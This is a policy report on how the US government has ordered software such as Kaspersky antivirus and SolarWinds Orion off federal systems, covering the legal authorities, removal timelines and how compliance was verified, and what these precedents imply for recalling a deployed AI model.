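# Government-wide orders to remove software, and what they show about recalling an AI model

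## How the US government orders software off its systems

A removal order legally requires many government agencies at once to stop using a named product and take it off their systems. The US government issued one in 2017 against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Orders followed in 2020 against SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program that intruders had tampered with; from 2022 against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app; and from 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI chatbot. The 2026 order against Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, was the first against a frontier AI model in wide government use.

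These orders are the nearest precedents for a model recall, which is the withdrawal of a deployed AI model from its users, whether by its maker, by the users or by government order. Officials might need a recall if someone finds a model unsafe. Judging what each precedent is worth requires knowing how long removal took, how complete it was and on what evidence, and whether it also happened on classified systems. The answers depend largely on which legal tool the government used, because no federal official below the president and Congress can order a product off every federal computer.

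### Directives from Homeland Security

The standard tool for civilian agencies, meaning those outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community, is the binding operational directive, which Congress provided for in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The U.S. Code defines it as a "compulsory direction to an agency" that protects federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. Under section 3553 of title 44, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, the Secretary of Homeland Security issues the directive in consultation with the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The OMB director can revise or repeal a directive that departs from OMB policy. The department does not have to warn the vendor first. Agency heads are legally required to comply,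 and the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tracks whether they do. CISA tracked 99 agencies, according to *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

The emergency directive is the faster form. The Secretary can issue one only in response to a known or suspected threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security, and can then order "any lawful action" in the operation of the system concerned. Congress requires the Secretary to state the reasons and the duration, choose the least intrusive means available and keep the directive to the shortest practicable period. These conditions suit an immediate shut-off better than a permanent ban. According to The Record's *CISA sunsets 10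 emergency directives*, CISA typically uses emergency directives to make agencies patch a particular flaw or stop an activity that attackers are exploiting, and it closed ten of them after concluding that they had served their purpose.

Neither kind of directive applies to national security systems. The U.S. Code defines these as systems used for intelligence, for cryptology connected with national security, for commanding military forces or as an integral part of a weapon, along with systems critical to military or intelligence missions and any system that classification rules protect at all times. Ordinary payroll, finance, logistics and personnel applications do not count as mission-critical. The directives also exclude systems that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency runs, or has others run for it, if a compromise of their information would have a "debilitating impact" on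 its mission. On this wording, some routine Pentagon systems could fall under a directive. A CISA official named Butera described the agency's reach more simply in remarks published by AFCEA, a military communications association: "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch." National security systems have their own cybersecurity requirements, which the U.S. Code requires an official called the National Manager to update at least every two years.

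A directive covers systems that a contractor runs for an agency, but the agency is responsible for complying. In June 2026 CISA issued a directive requiring civilian agencies to prioritize security updates by risk, as Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), this directive does not apply to contractors, and CISA instead told agencies to review their contracts. If the government ordered an AI model removed, agencies would likewise have to use their contracts to apply the order to companies that use the model in running agency systems.

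The statute also may not cover every dangerous model. It defines information security as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. This clearly covers a model that leaks data or breaks into systems, but it is much harder to apply to one that stays within its authorized access and gives officials dangerously bad advice.

### Congress, the White House and the budget office

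An act of Congress can cover civilian and military agencies together, but Congress has to pass it first. The clearest example is the No TikTok on Government Devices Act of December 2022. It gave the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove TikTok from their information technology, in consultation with officials who included the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The act also required exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security researchers. OMB usually issues instructions for carrying out such laws by memorandum.

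A president can also tell agencies directly to stop using software, as President Trump did with Claude in a 2026 social media post. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review shortly afterward could not tell whether anyone had started or completed the procedures in the two statutes the instruction seemed to rest on, and they told contractors that no binding exclusion existed yet. Anthropic had already said it would challenge any formal exclusion in court.

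### Excluding a supplier

Those two statutes work through procurement. Each requires a formal finding that a product or its supplier poses a supply chain risk. Agencies can then exclude the supplier from contracts and, under one procedure, remove products they have already installed.

That one procedure belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. The U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, section 1323 of title 41, gives an interagency council under an OMB chair the job of recommending two sorts of order. An exclusion order keeps a supplier or product out of future purchases, and a removal order takes a product off agency information systems. The council has to explain which milder measures it considered and why they would not do. The supplier then has 30 days to object. After that the decision passes to one of three officials:

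- the Secretary of Homeland Security, for civilian agencies;
- the Secretary of Defense, for the Defense Department and for national security systems, apart from those that hold sensitive compartmented information (intelligence under especially tight access rules);
- the Director of National Intelligence, for the intelligence community and for those compartmented systems.

A government-wide ban therefore requires three orders, each from a different official. If all three issue orders, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, helps remove the product from shared contracts. Agencies must comply but can ask for exceptions. The official who issued each order must review it at least once a year.

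The government took almost seven years to issue its first public order under FASCSA, against Acronis AG, a maker of backup and security software. The Director of National Intelligence issued it for the intelligence community and compartmented systems only. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the order took effect on July 11, 2025 and has no end date, but it did not appear on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, until September 18. Contractors relying on the site would have learned of it about ten weeks late. Also on September 18, GSA announced that it would apply the order to its own schedule contracts, from which many agencies buy, so an order can spread beyond the systems controlled by the official who issued it.

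The order reaches companies through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30. *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts, explains how the clause works. Contractors have to check SAM.gov at least once every three months, which is a long interval if a product might already be dangerous. They also have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supplied or used the product, and report what they find. The prohibition applies only to new and modified contracts. Under an older contract, the company has to report its use of the product, and the agency then decides whether to amend or end the contract.

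FASCSA also lets each agency head act alone, under section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend the action, the supplier gets 30 days to respond, and the agency head must find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work. In an urgent national security case, the agency can act first and give notice later. The law covers cloud computing services "of all types" and products with embedded information technology, so an AI model would qualify whether an agency rents it or buys it as part of another product. But the agency can only restrict purchasing, by excluding a bidder, finding a supplier not responsible, or refusing a subcontractor, and none of these actions removes software that is already installed.

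The military counterpart, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*), has the same gap. It lets the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force exclude a supplier from contracts connected with national security systems. They must make a written finding and notify Congress. If they also withhold their reasons on security grounds, the supplier cannot contest the exclusion through a bid protest or in federal court.

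Both statutes are written to address deliberate wrongdoing. Section 3252 defines supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and section 4713 refers to "any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product. If a developer trains an AI model in good faith and it turns out to behave dangerously, nobody has sabotaged it, though a government lawyer could perhaps read the statutes broadly enough to cover it. A Homeland Security directive requires only a "vulnerability", but it doesn't cover the military and intelligence systems where a malfunctioning model might do the most damage.

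### The steps of an order

The 2017 directive against Kaspersky, available in full in CISA's *Removal of Kaspersky-branded Products*, shows the usual sequence. Agencies had 30 days to search their systems and report which products they had found, on how many endpoints (individual computers and other devices), and by what method. An agency that found nothing had to report that too. The description of the method is useful because a report of "none found" is reliable only if the search was thorough.

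Each agency had to give the department a plan by day 60, listing the contracts involved, the work that the affected machines did, the security functions that would be lost, the proposed replacement, the costs and a timeline. Agencies had to begin removal at day 90 and report progress every 30 days until the product was gone. The directive left the finishing date to each agency's plan, so working out how long an order took requires the last agency's final report, which is much harder to find than the date of the order.

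Someone then has to certify that the work is complete. In the Kaspersky case, the department said it would rely on agencies' own reports and on "independent validation measures". These are very different kinds of evidence. A self-report is an agency's or contractor's own statement that it complied, and GAO found that the department did not consistently check such statements under its directives.

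Exemptions and embedded components also limit what a claim of full removal can mean. An exemption is written permission to keep using a banned product for a stated purpose. The TikTok law requires agencies that use one of its exceptions to document how they reduce the risk. An embedded component is a vendor's code inside another company's product. CISA's directive did not cover Kaspersky code embedded in this way, so an agency could truthfully report that it had finished while the code still ran on its machines under another brand.

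### What "removed" means for an AI model

Removing antivirus software from a computer is a fairly definite event, but "removing" an AI model can mean any of four outcomes.

A memo can get staff to stop using the model in an afternoon, but their accounts still work. Unless someone reads the usage logs, the evidence that they stopped is mostly their own reports.

Someone may cut access by closing accounts, revoking the keys that let other software call the model, or blocking the connection. This is also quick, and an outsider can test it by trying to connect. But it is just as quick to undo, and the model still exists.

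Whoever holds copies of the model weights may delete them. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it without the maker's help. Deletion has to cover backups and any version that an agency has trained further on its own data. Complete deletion is difficult to prove, because an inspector who confirms that a file is missing from one machine can hardly confirm that no other copy exists.

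Finally, agencies may replace the products built on the model. A contractor's document-search tool may send every query to the model without showing its name. Switching to another model requires finding and retesting such tools, because the new model will answer the same instructions differently. This step is likely to take the longest, and an order based on the Kaspersky directive would miss these products.

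An official who announces that a model is "off government systems" could mean any of these. The exclusion powers in section 4713 and section 3252 do not guarantee any of them, because stopping new purchases doesn't remove existing copies or accounts.

### Hosted and installed models

How hard each outcome is depends on where the model's weights are stored. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its maker or to a cloud company. The agency sends it text and receives an answer, but never holds the weights. The host can end the service for every agency by changing its own machines, so nobody has to search agency computers. Central control already speeds up ordinary security work. Cloud.gov, a government platform that runs software for agencies, has a target of 24 to 48 hours for carrying out emergency directives, according to *CISA Emergency & Binding Operational Directives*. That target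 is for fixing software flaws. Withdrawing a model on which daily work depends would be a larger job, but central control would help in the same way. However, several companies may host the same model. If an agency can reach it through the maker, a cloud provider and a contractor's product, all three routes have to be closed.

An installed model is a copy on the agency's own machines. On a closed network, one with no connection to the internet, the maker cannot switch the copy off or see whether anyone is running it. The copy keeps working after the contract ends and after the maker withdraws the model everywhere else. Only people with access to the network can delete it or confirm that it has been deleted. In some intermediate arrangements, a cloud company runs the model inside a data center reserved for classified work. The cloud company can cut off access, but the maker may have no connection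 to the data center.

A closed network that exists to protect classified information is by definition a national security system. Homeland Security directives do not apply to such systems, so the duty to search, plan and report every 30 days would not apply unless the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence imposed something similar.

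## Kaspersky antivirus, 2017

Kaspersky Lab is a Moscow-based cybersecurity company that sells antivirus software. Antivirus programs need access to almost every file on a computer, since malicious code can hide anywhere, and they regularly send suspicious files to their maker and receive updates from it. By 2017, US officials feared that Russian intelligence services could use this connection to copy government files or plant their own code. The services could do so without the company's consent, because Russian law allows the Federal Security Service to demand help from Russian companies and intercept their traffic.

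Parts of the government knew of the danger about three years before it issued a public order. Jeanette Manfra, then Homeland Security's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, told a House subcommittee in November 2017 that an intelligence assessment had circulated in 2014 and that most large departments began avoiding Kaspersky around that time. Smaller agencies could not consult classified information when they bought software, and they kept buying security packages that contained Kaspersky, according to Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017).

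### From delisting to directive

In July 2017, the General Services Administration took the first public step by removing Kaspersky from its lists of pre-approved vendors for information technology and for digital photographic equipment. This made new purchases more expensive and awkward, but it didn't affect the copies that agencies already had.

On September 13 the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01. She had considered and rejected debarment, the standard procedure for shutting a contractor out of government business. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted her reasons in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Debarment would have applied only to future contracts, and only for a limited time. Agencies would not have had to uninstall anything, and other companies could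 still have sold them Kaspersky products.

Duke based the directive on what Russia could do with the software's access and did not accuse Kaspersky of wrongdoing. Two months later, Manfra testified that the department had no conclusive evidence of a breach. Officials would probably be in a similar position with an AI model that had failed a safety test but had not yet harmed anyone.

### A date to start, widely reported as a date to finish

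The directive gave agencies until October 13 (day 30) to report what they had found, until November 12 (day 60) to submit a removal plan, and until December 12 (day 90) to start removal unless the department told them otherwise.

The last step required agencies to "begin to implement the agency plan of action" at 90 days, according to the signed original published by CISA. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) also used the word "begin", as did Manfra (2017) in her written testimony to the House, *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive*. The law firm Thompson Hine (2017) explained the schedule correctly to its clients that September.

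Much of the press mistook day 90 for the deadline to finish removing the software. Business Insurance (2017) reported that agencies had to discontinue use within 90 days. The Register's *US Homeland Security says hardly any Kaspersky software left on federal networks* (2017) and The Washington Times (2017) made the same mistake, as did the district court in the introduction to its opinion, though its detailed chronology is correct. Each agency set its own finishing date, so the directive does not show that the government can clear a product from its systems in 90 days.

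The 90 days were meant more to let Kaspersky reply than to allow time for uninstalling software. The Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018) explains that the department wanted to give the company time to respond and Acting Secretary Duke time to consider the response. Kaspersky got 45 days and a one-week extension, filed its objections on November 10 and met officials on November 29. Duke confirmed the directive without changes on December 6. Agencies were free to act sooner, and some did, although the department had not advised them to.

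### What agencies found

When Manfra testified on November 14, a month after the first deadline, 96 of the 102 agencies had reported. According to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017), she described the other six as very small agencies without the resources to do the search and said her department was helping them. She refused to name them, partly because attackers might then know where to look.

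Manfra said that about 15 percent of the agencies that had reported so far had found Kaspersky products (Lethbridge News Now, *US official*). That is roughly fourteen agencies, and the final count, after every agency had reported, was also fourteen.

Most of these agencies had not set out to buy Kaspersky. Manfra said the software usually came with something else, such as a larger package of security services or a new computer with the antivirus already installed. An agency that checked only its purchase records would have missed those copies.

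Manfra's figures count agencies, so an agency with one copy counts the same as an agency with thousands. The value of the licenses gives a better idea of scale. Kaspersky told the court that federal agencies' active licenses in September 2017 were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03 percent of its American subsidiary's annual US sales. That sum may omit some bundled copies, but the product was clearly marginal in the federal government, and agencies could replace it with any of several competing products.

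Removal was correspondingly quick where a date is known. NASA's chief information officer testified that her agency had been clear of Kaspersky since October 13. GAO later examined 12 agencies and learned that ten had found no Kaspersky software, one had removed it before day 60, and one had finished removing it on December 6. Both agencies that had the software therefore finished before the directive required them to start. The remaining agencies were slower, and had submitted plans but not yet acted on them when Duke made her final decision on December 6.

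Even a small product takes some work to replace. Grant Schneider, the government's chief information security officer, told the court that switching an agency to a different antivirus program normally takes considerable money and resources, because staff have to test and install the new program and get a new security authorization for the system.

### When removal was complete

By April 2018, about seven months after the directive, every civilian agency had either removed its Kaspersky-branded products or attested that it had none. GAO took this from Homeland Security's own annual report to Congress. The department closed the directive in July.

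At a Senate hearing on May 8, Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had led the campaign in Congress against Kaspersky, said she was pleased that all agencies had complied. But Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen then said that contractors were still searching their systems and that many outside suppliers "weren't even aware that they had Kaspersky on their systems and within their products" (The Washington Times, 2018). She called the effort "pretty advanced" but gave no date for its completion. She also wanted to be able to "pause and turn off contracts the moment we have a concern", and said the department was looking for ways to do this under its existing powers.

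These two accounts seem to conflict, because the directive covered systems that contractors run for agencies. If contractors were still searching in May, some agencies may have reported in April before the work was finished. Manfra had seen this risk in November. Her department had let each agency decide which contractors to include, and it was unclear whether agencies always included subcontractors. She was confident that large departments had checked their contractors thoroughly, but less confident about smaller departments.

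Nielsen's remarks suggest another explanation, that the contractors were looking for something the directive had left out. She spoke of needing to know what was "embedded" in the software and services that contractors provide.

### Code inside other companies' products

Besides embedded code and national security systems, the directive left out two services, Kaspersky Threat Intelligence and Kaspersky Security Training.

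The two services were probably a minor omission, since neither is an antivirus program with access to every file on a machine. Embedded components were a much larger omission. An ordinary inventory scan can find a Kaspersky program that comes installed on a new computer, because the program appears under its own name. Kaspersky code built into another company's software or equipment carries that company's name, so an agency can usually find it only by asking the seller, who may have to ask a supplier. Nielsen's testimony showed that sellers often did not know whether their products contained Kaspersky code.

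Agencies started this search late. In February 2018, when most of the work the directive required was done, government lawyers wrote that agencies had "begun to prepare for the arduous task" of combing hardware and software for Kaspersky code. The lawyers were arguing that no agency would now buy more of the software, so they had reason to stress how much trouble it caused, but their description fits what Nielsen said three months later.

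Removing the Kaspersky code embedded in other products is probably the closer precedent for recalling an AI model. The fourteen agencies removed a visible program that few people depended on. An AI model that reaches an agency through a contractor's product would be more like the embedded code, and nobody has published a date by which agencies had found all of that code.

### The statutory ban

Congress closed the directive's gaps with section 1634 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2018, the annual law that sets defense policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee first proposed a ban covering only the Defense Department. Shaheen offered an amendment to extend the ban to the whole government, and Congress adopted a version of her amendment. President Trump signed the act on December 12, 2017, the day the directive required agencies to start removing the software.

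Section 1634 bars every part of the federal government from using hardware, software or services that Kaspersky developed or provided "in whole or in part", a phrase that covers embedded components. The ban also covers the two services that the directive had left out, and it makes no exception for military or intelligence systems. It took effect on October 1, 2018, which gave agencies almost ten months to prepare for the wider search. Embedded Kaspersky code remained legal on government systems for more than a year after the directive.

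The section applies to federal bodies, so the government needed a contract clause to bind its suppliers. That clause, FAR 52.204-23, bars contractors from supplying Kaspersky products for government use and from using them to produce what they deliver under the contract. It works on the same principle as the later FASCSA clause and has the same weakness, which is that a contractor can only report what it knows is in its products.

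Congress also told the Secretary of Defense to review how the government removes suspect products from its networks and to report on the legal powers available, which suggests that lawmakers expected to need such an order again.

### The court challenge

Kaspersky sued in December 2017 to challenge the directive, arguing that Homeland Security had denied it due process and broken the rules for administrative decisions. In January it asked the court to suspend the directive while the case went on. The government replied that winning would not help the company because the statutory ban would still stand, so in February Kaspersky filed a second suit against the statute. Soon afterward it withdrew its request for a suspension.

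The second suit relied on the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish a named party without a trial. The district court dismissed both suits on May 30, 2018, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissals on November 30. The central question was whether Congress had meant to punish Kaspersky or to protect government computers. Judge Tatel (2018), writing for a unanimous panel in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, concluded that removing a security risk is a conventional response to it. The government had stopped only its own use of the products, and all other customers could still buy them.

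Kaspersky had argued that Congress could have left the matter to the debarment process, which has procedural protections. Tatel answered, much as Duke had, that debarment stops new contracts but does not remove software already installed. He called debarment "the worst of all worlds", since Kaspersky would still have lost its government business and the computers would still have been at risk.

The courts never decided whether the directive itself was lawful. They dismissed Kaspersky's suit against it because the company had nothing to gain from winning once the statute was in place. Government lawyers had argued that Kaspersky was not entitled to a hearing before the directive, and that judges could not review such decisions under the law on administrative procedure. If Homeland Security issued a directive against an AI company and Congress did not follow it with a statute, a court might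 have to rule on these arguments, and a judge could suspend the order in the meantime.

### How anyone knew

The claim that every civilian agency had removed Kaspersky rests almost entirely on the agencies' own reports. Manfra's department had also promised independent checks, and she said in November 2017 that it was using its government-wide network sensors to look for computers contacting Kaspersky's internet addresses. This could expose a copy that an agency had missed or failed to mention, but it could not prove that none were left, because a computer may be disconnected and embedded code may get its updates through another company's servers.

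GAO did not count anything the sensors detected as validation. It reviewed five directives that still had requirements in force in December 2018 and found that CISA had independently checked agencies' work on two of them. For the other three, including the Kaspersky directive, CISA had relied on agencies' own reports. CISA officials said that many of the devices were inside agency networks, where their scans could not detect them, and that they lacked the staff to inspect them by hand.

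The department's 2015 directive on critical vulnerabilities shows what a real check looks like. It gave agencies 30 days to fix serious flaws in systems that are reachable from the internet. The department scanned those systems itself, sent each agency a weekly report, and could see whether a flaw was still there. GAO published the results for four years:

| Year from May 21 | Flaws fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix |
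|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 |
| 2017 | 85% | 6 |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 |

Compliance rose to 87 percent by 2017 and fell sharply in the fourth year, which officials blamed on a 35-day government shutdown. Scanning detected both changes. By contrast, agencies reported complete success in removing Kaspersky, but no later measurement could have shown whether the software had come back on the next batch of computers.

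The 87 percent measured under the 2015 directive and the 100 percent reported under the Kaspersky directive are not directly comparable, because fixing a constant stream of new flaws is harder than deleting one program from fourteen agencies. But even the best measured result under the 2015 directive left about one flaw in eight open past the deadline, which is a reason to be cautious about any perfect score that nobody has checked.

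A third directive gives more direct reason for doubt. In 2016 the department told agencies to secure certain firewalls and other network devices within 45 days. After six months they had dealt with about half of the affected devices, and the department reported the job complete in October 2018, roughly two years late. It again relied on the agencies' own reports. When GAO asked the 12 agencies in its sample for evidence, two could not show that they had done everything required.

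The 12 agencies did better on Kaspersky, since all of them said they had made the search on time. However, GAO drew its sample from agencies that spent more than $30 million a year on cybersecurity. That left out the small agencies, which had missed the reporting deadline and whose contractor checks Manfra had doubted. The audit is fairly good evidence about well-funded agencies but provides little evidence about the small ones, where a forgotten copy was most likely to be.

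The department closed the directive in July 2018, but it may have done so without confirming that agencies had met every requirement. Its draft procedures allow it to close a directive either after validating full compliance or when a law has replaced the directive, as section 1634 had done. CISA could have inspected some machines, though not all of them. GAO recommended that the department develop a strategy for checking a selection of agencies' reports, giving priority to the greatest risks, and the department agreed.

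### The 2024 sales ban

Private companies and individuals in the United States could still buy Kaspersky products for nearly seven years after the directive, until the Commerce Department ended this in 2024. According to CISA's *BOD 17-01*, the company may no longer provide antivirus software or cybersecurity products and services in the United States or to US persons, whether directly or through others. The Commerce Department's determination does not cover Kaspersky's threat intelligence and security training services, the same two that agencies could keep under the 2017 directive, so CISA overstates the prohibition when it describes it as "without exception".

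The two measures also apply to different parties. The 2017 directive required users to remove the software, while the 2024 prohibition bars the seller from providing it. As CISA describes it, the prohibition does not require owners to delete installed copies, so it alone would not have removed the software from government computers. It would make old copies steadily less useful, though, because antivirus software needs constant updates to recognize new threats and Kaspersky could no longer lawfully supply them. A supply ban would have much less effect on an installed AI model, which keeps running without its maker's support.

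## SolarWinds Orion, 2020

Administrators use SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor network traffic and manage connected devices, so an Orion server communicates with much of the network and holds passwords for doing so. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), intruders broke into SolarWinds as early as January 2019 and first inserted test code into Orion. In February 2020 they started adding a back door, a hidden program that can give an outsider remote access to the computer running it. SolarWinds unknowingly shipped the back door in several updates, available from late March to early June. Once installed, the back door stayed inactive for about two weeks, then sent the intruders information about the system, which they used to choose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered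 update and that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100. The victims included nine federal agencies. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The Kaspersky directive dealt with something Russia might do, so officials had time to hear the company's objections for 90 days. The Orion attack was already under way, inside a product many agencies used to run their networks. A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November 2020 and announced it in December. CISA responded with an emergency directive, the faster form of order.

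### The order of December 13

CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01 on a Sunday night, according to its press statement in APMdigest's *SolarWinds Orion Hacked at Multiple US Government Agencies*. CISA asked for completion reports by noon on Monday.

The directive covered Orion versions 2019.4 through 2020.2.1 HF1 ("HF" stands for hotfix, a small corrective update). It was therefore narrower than a ban on SolarWinds or on Orion as a whole. SolarWinds was working on a patch, but CISA knew of no remedy that night except disconnection, and it told agencies not to reinstall Orion with any new patch until it gave further guidance. The text in CISA's *ED 21-01* set out these steps:

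1. Agencies with the necessary expertise first had to copy the memory or operating system of every machine running a listed version. They then had to search for new user accounts and check stored network traffic for signs of intruders. Agencies without the expertise went straight to the next step.
2. All affected agencies had to disconnect Orion or power it down immediately. They could not rejoin the Windows machines it ran on to their networks until CISA told them to.
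3. They had to block outside traffic to and from any machine that had ever run Orion, in any version, and remove whatever accounts and footholds the intruders had created.
4. By noon on December 14, they had to report any sign of the back door, such as a particular tampered file. Each department's chief information officer also had to attest that the affected machines were off or disconnected.

Copying came first because a computer loses the contents of its memory when it is turned off, and much of the evidence of an intrusion may exist only there. But the back door stayed connected while staff made the copy. CISA later explained that agencies able to make copies, or looking for a company to make them, should take the machine off the network but leave it running. Other agencies should turn it off.

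An AI recall would raise a similar conflict, because deleting every copy of a dangerous model at once would also destroy what investigators need to find out why it was dangerous. Someone would have to keep a secured copy and the logs of what the model had done.

The directive also required agencies to assume that the intruders had compromised every machine Orion monitored, rebuild them all from trusted sources, and change every password that Orion used or stored. CISA set no deadline for this much larger job, which could mean rebuilding almost everything on a large network. Less than four weeks later, CISA replaced the requirement with rules that depended on what each agency's investigation had found.

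### How quickly agencies complied

CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee in March 2021 that every civilian agency that reported using an affected version had taken it offline within 72 hours (*Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, 2021). He repeated the figure to the same committee in May (*Prevention, Response, and Recovery*, 2021). The corresponding claim about Kaspersky came about seven months after the Kaspersky directive.

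The 72 hours ended on Wednesday night, more than two days after the Monday deadline for completion reports. Wales did not say how many agencies had met that deadline or how many of the 102 civilian agencies had reported an affected version. The figure would still have been 100 percent if an agency had overlooked its only copy, because that agency would have had nothing to report.

Norma Krayem, a former senior official at several departments, raised this risk that same week. She told Inside Cybersecurity that if agencies were struggling to find Orion on their systems, as reported, the problem was larger than anyone yet knew. Agencies did keep poor records. Vijay D'Souza, a GAO director, testified in *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2021) that 19 of 23 civilian agencies had no approach for identifying and documenting their technology supply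 chains. Still, an Orion server is probably harder to forget than a bundled antivirus program, because network staff work with it regularly and it keeps contacting other machines.

As with Kaspersky, CISA could see little of what happened inside agencies. Wales said in May that CISA had traditionally monitored only internet traffic, and that agencies were responsible for monitoring their own internal networks and cloud accounts. The 72-hour figure therefore appears to be based on attestations by chief information officers.

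GAO reported a more modest result for the directive as a whole. A CISA official told its auditors that "the majority" of agencies with affected versions had completed the required steps, which by then included investigation as well as disconnection. GAO also compiled what 23 large civilian agencies had reported about themselves:

| What agencies reported | Yes | No | Not applicable, no answer or unable to say |
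|---|---|---|---|
| Saw suspicious activity on their networks | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Carried out a forensic investigation | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Had enough records to reconstruct the past 180 days in their cloud accounts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

The 14 reports of no suspicious activity are reliable only if the agencies had adequate records. Six agencies lacked the records to tell what had happened in their cloud accounts, and GAO's totals do not show how many of those six were among the 14. Only five agencies reported suspicious activity, although the government counted nine compromised agencies. Some of the nine may have been outside GAO's group or may have discovered the intrusion after they reported, but the gap is another reason to be cautious about self-reports.

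At least one independent review examined an agency's compliance. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Final Management Letter* (2021) covers how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, carried out the directive in December 2020 and January 2021. The inspector general did not release the letter because it contains sensitive details of the commission's technology, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with the commission's attestation. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022), which covers systems outside the directive, is classified except for a redacted copy.

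### Asking the outside hosts

The directive also applied to systems that cloud companies and other organizations ran for agencies. CISA could reach some of these companies through FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use. Approved providers were told to coordinate with their agency customers, but CISA knew that agencies also relied on providers outside the program.

CISA therefore left the search to the agencies. On December 18, in its first supplement to the directive, it told each agency to identify its outside providers and ask them directly whether they were affected (*Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance*). In the January 6 version, it made each agency responsible for inventorying all its externally hosted systems, whether or not the host had FedRAMP approval.

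If one federal agency hosted systems for another, the host had to report any incident and its customers did not have to. If a commercial company was the host, the customer agency had to report the incident, name the service and the affected systems, and describe the data exposed to the provider.

This procedure went further than the Kaspersky directive, which left out code embedded in other companies' products. It still depended on each agency having a complete list of its providers and on each provider answering correctly. A company with many government customers also had to answer the same question many times. Agencies could use the same procedure to find an AI model behind a contractor's service, though the contractor might have to ask its own suppliers.

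### Why disconnection did not end the matter

Disconnecting Orion closed one way into a network. By December 2020 the intruders had been inside some networks for months, and at the agencies that interested them they had moved into other systems. Wales testified that the intruders used privileges gained on an agency's own network to get past the identity checks on its Microsoft Office 365 cloud accounts, which gave them access to email and other data. This access did not depend on Orion, so it could continue after the agency disconnected the Orion server.

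Wales told the senators that some victims had suffered related Office 365 intrusions before SolarWinds shipped the back door in Orion, and that investigators had not yet identified how the attackers got in. He urged them to treat the affair as a sustained campaign and "not simply a SolarWinds compromise". An order that named only Orion could not deal with intrusions that had not involved it.

Evicting the intruders took far longer than disconnecting Orion. CISA published its first eviction guidance in March 2021. On April 22 it ordered agencies with evidence of further intrusion to complete the work by noon on July 16, seven months after the original directive. The agencies first had to trace the intruders and find out how far the intrusion had spread. If they found more activity, they had to isolate the affected networks, remove the intruders and rebuild the damaged systems. As with Kaspersky,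 the published deadline was not firm. An agency that discovered an intrusion later had 90 days from then, and one that could not finish on time had to submit a plan with its own completion date.

By August 2021, eight agencies had reported finishing the tracing stage. Judging by their own reports, four did not need to go further. The other four had completed the eviction or planned to, with some departures from CISA's instructions. In January 2022, GAO described the response as ongoing. It wrote that CISA's work with agencies had given "a degree of confidence" that the intruders were gone, but that they might have kept undiscovered access. The interagency group set up to coordinate the response had dissolved in April 2021, before the eviction deadline.

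Missing records made the search harder. Some agencies kept logs of network activity for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none. Even a 180-day log reached back only to mid-June 2020, by which time customers could no longer download the tampered updates, so it would probably have missed the original break-in. GAO obtained 12 agencies' reviews of how they had handled this attack and a later one on Microsoft Exchange email servers. Eight agencies said gaps in their records had prevented a quick response, and five had needed new or modified tools. The White House budget office set stricter logging requirements in August 2021.

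Expert help was also limited. Wales testified that CISA had assisted every agency that asked, without delay. But the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that CISA had lacked the backup communications, staff and secure space to respond effectively. More than two years after the attack, CISA was still short of resources and staff and had gaps in its planning, according to FCW's *CISA still has work to do to fix agency weaknesses* (2023). A recall of an AI model could run into the same limits if many agencies needed the same few specialists at once.

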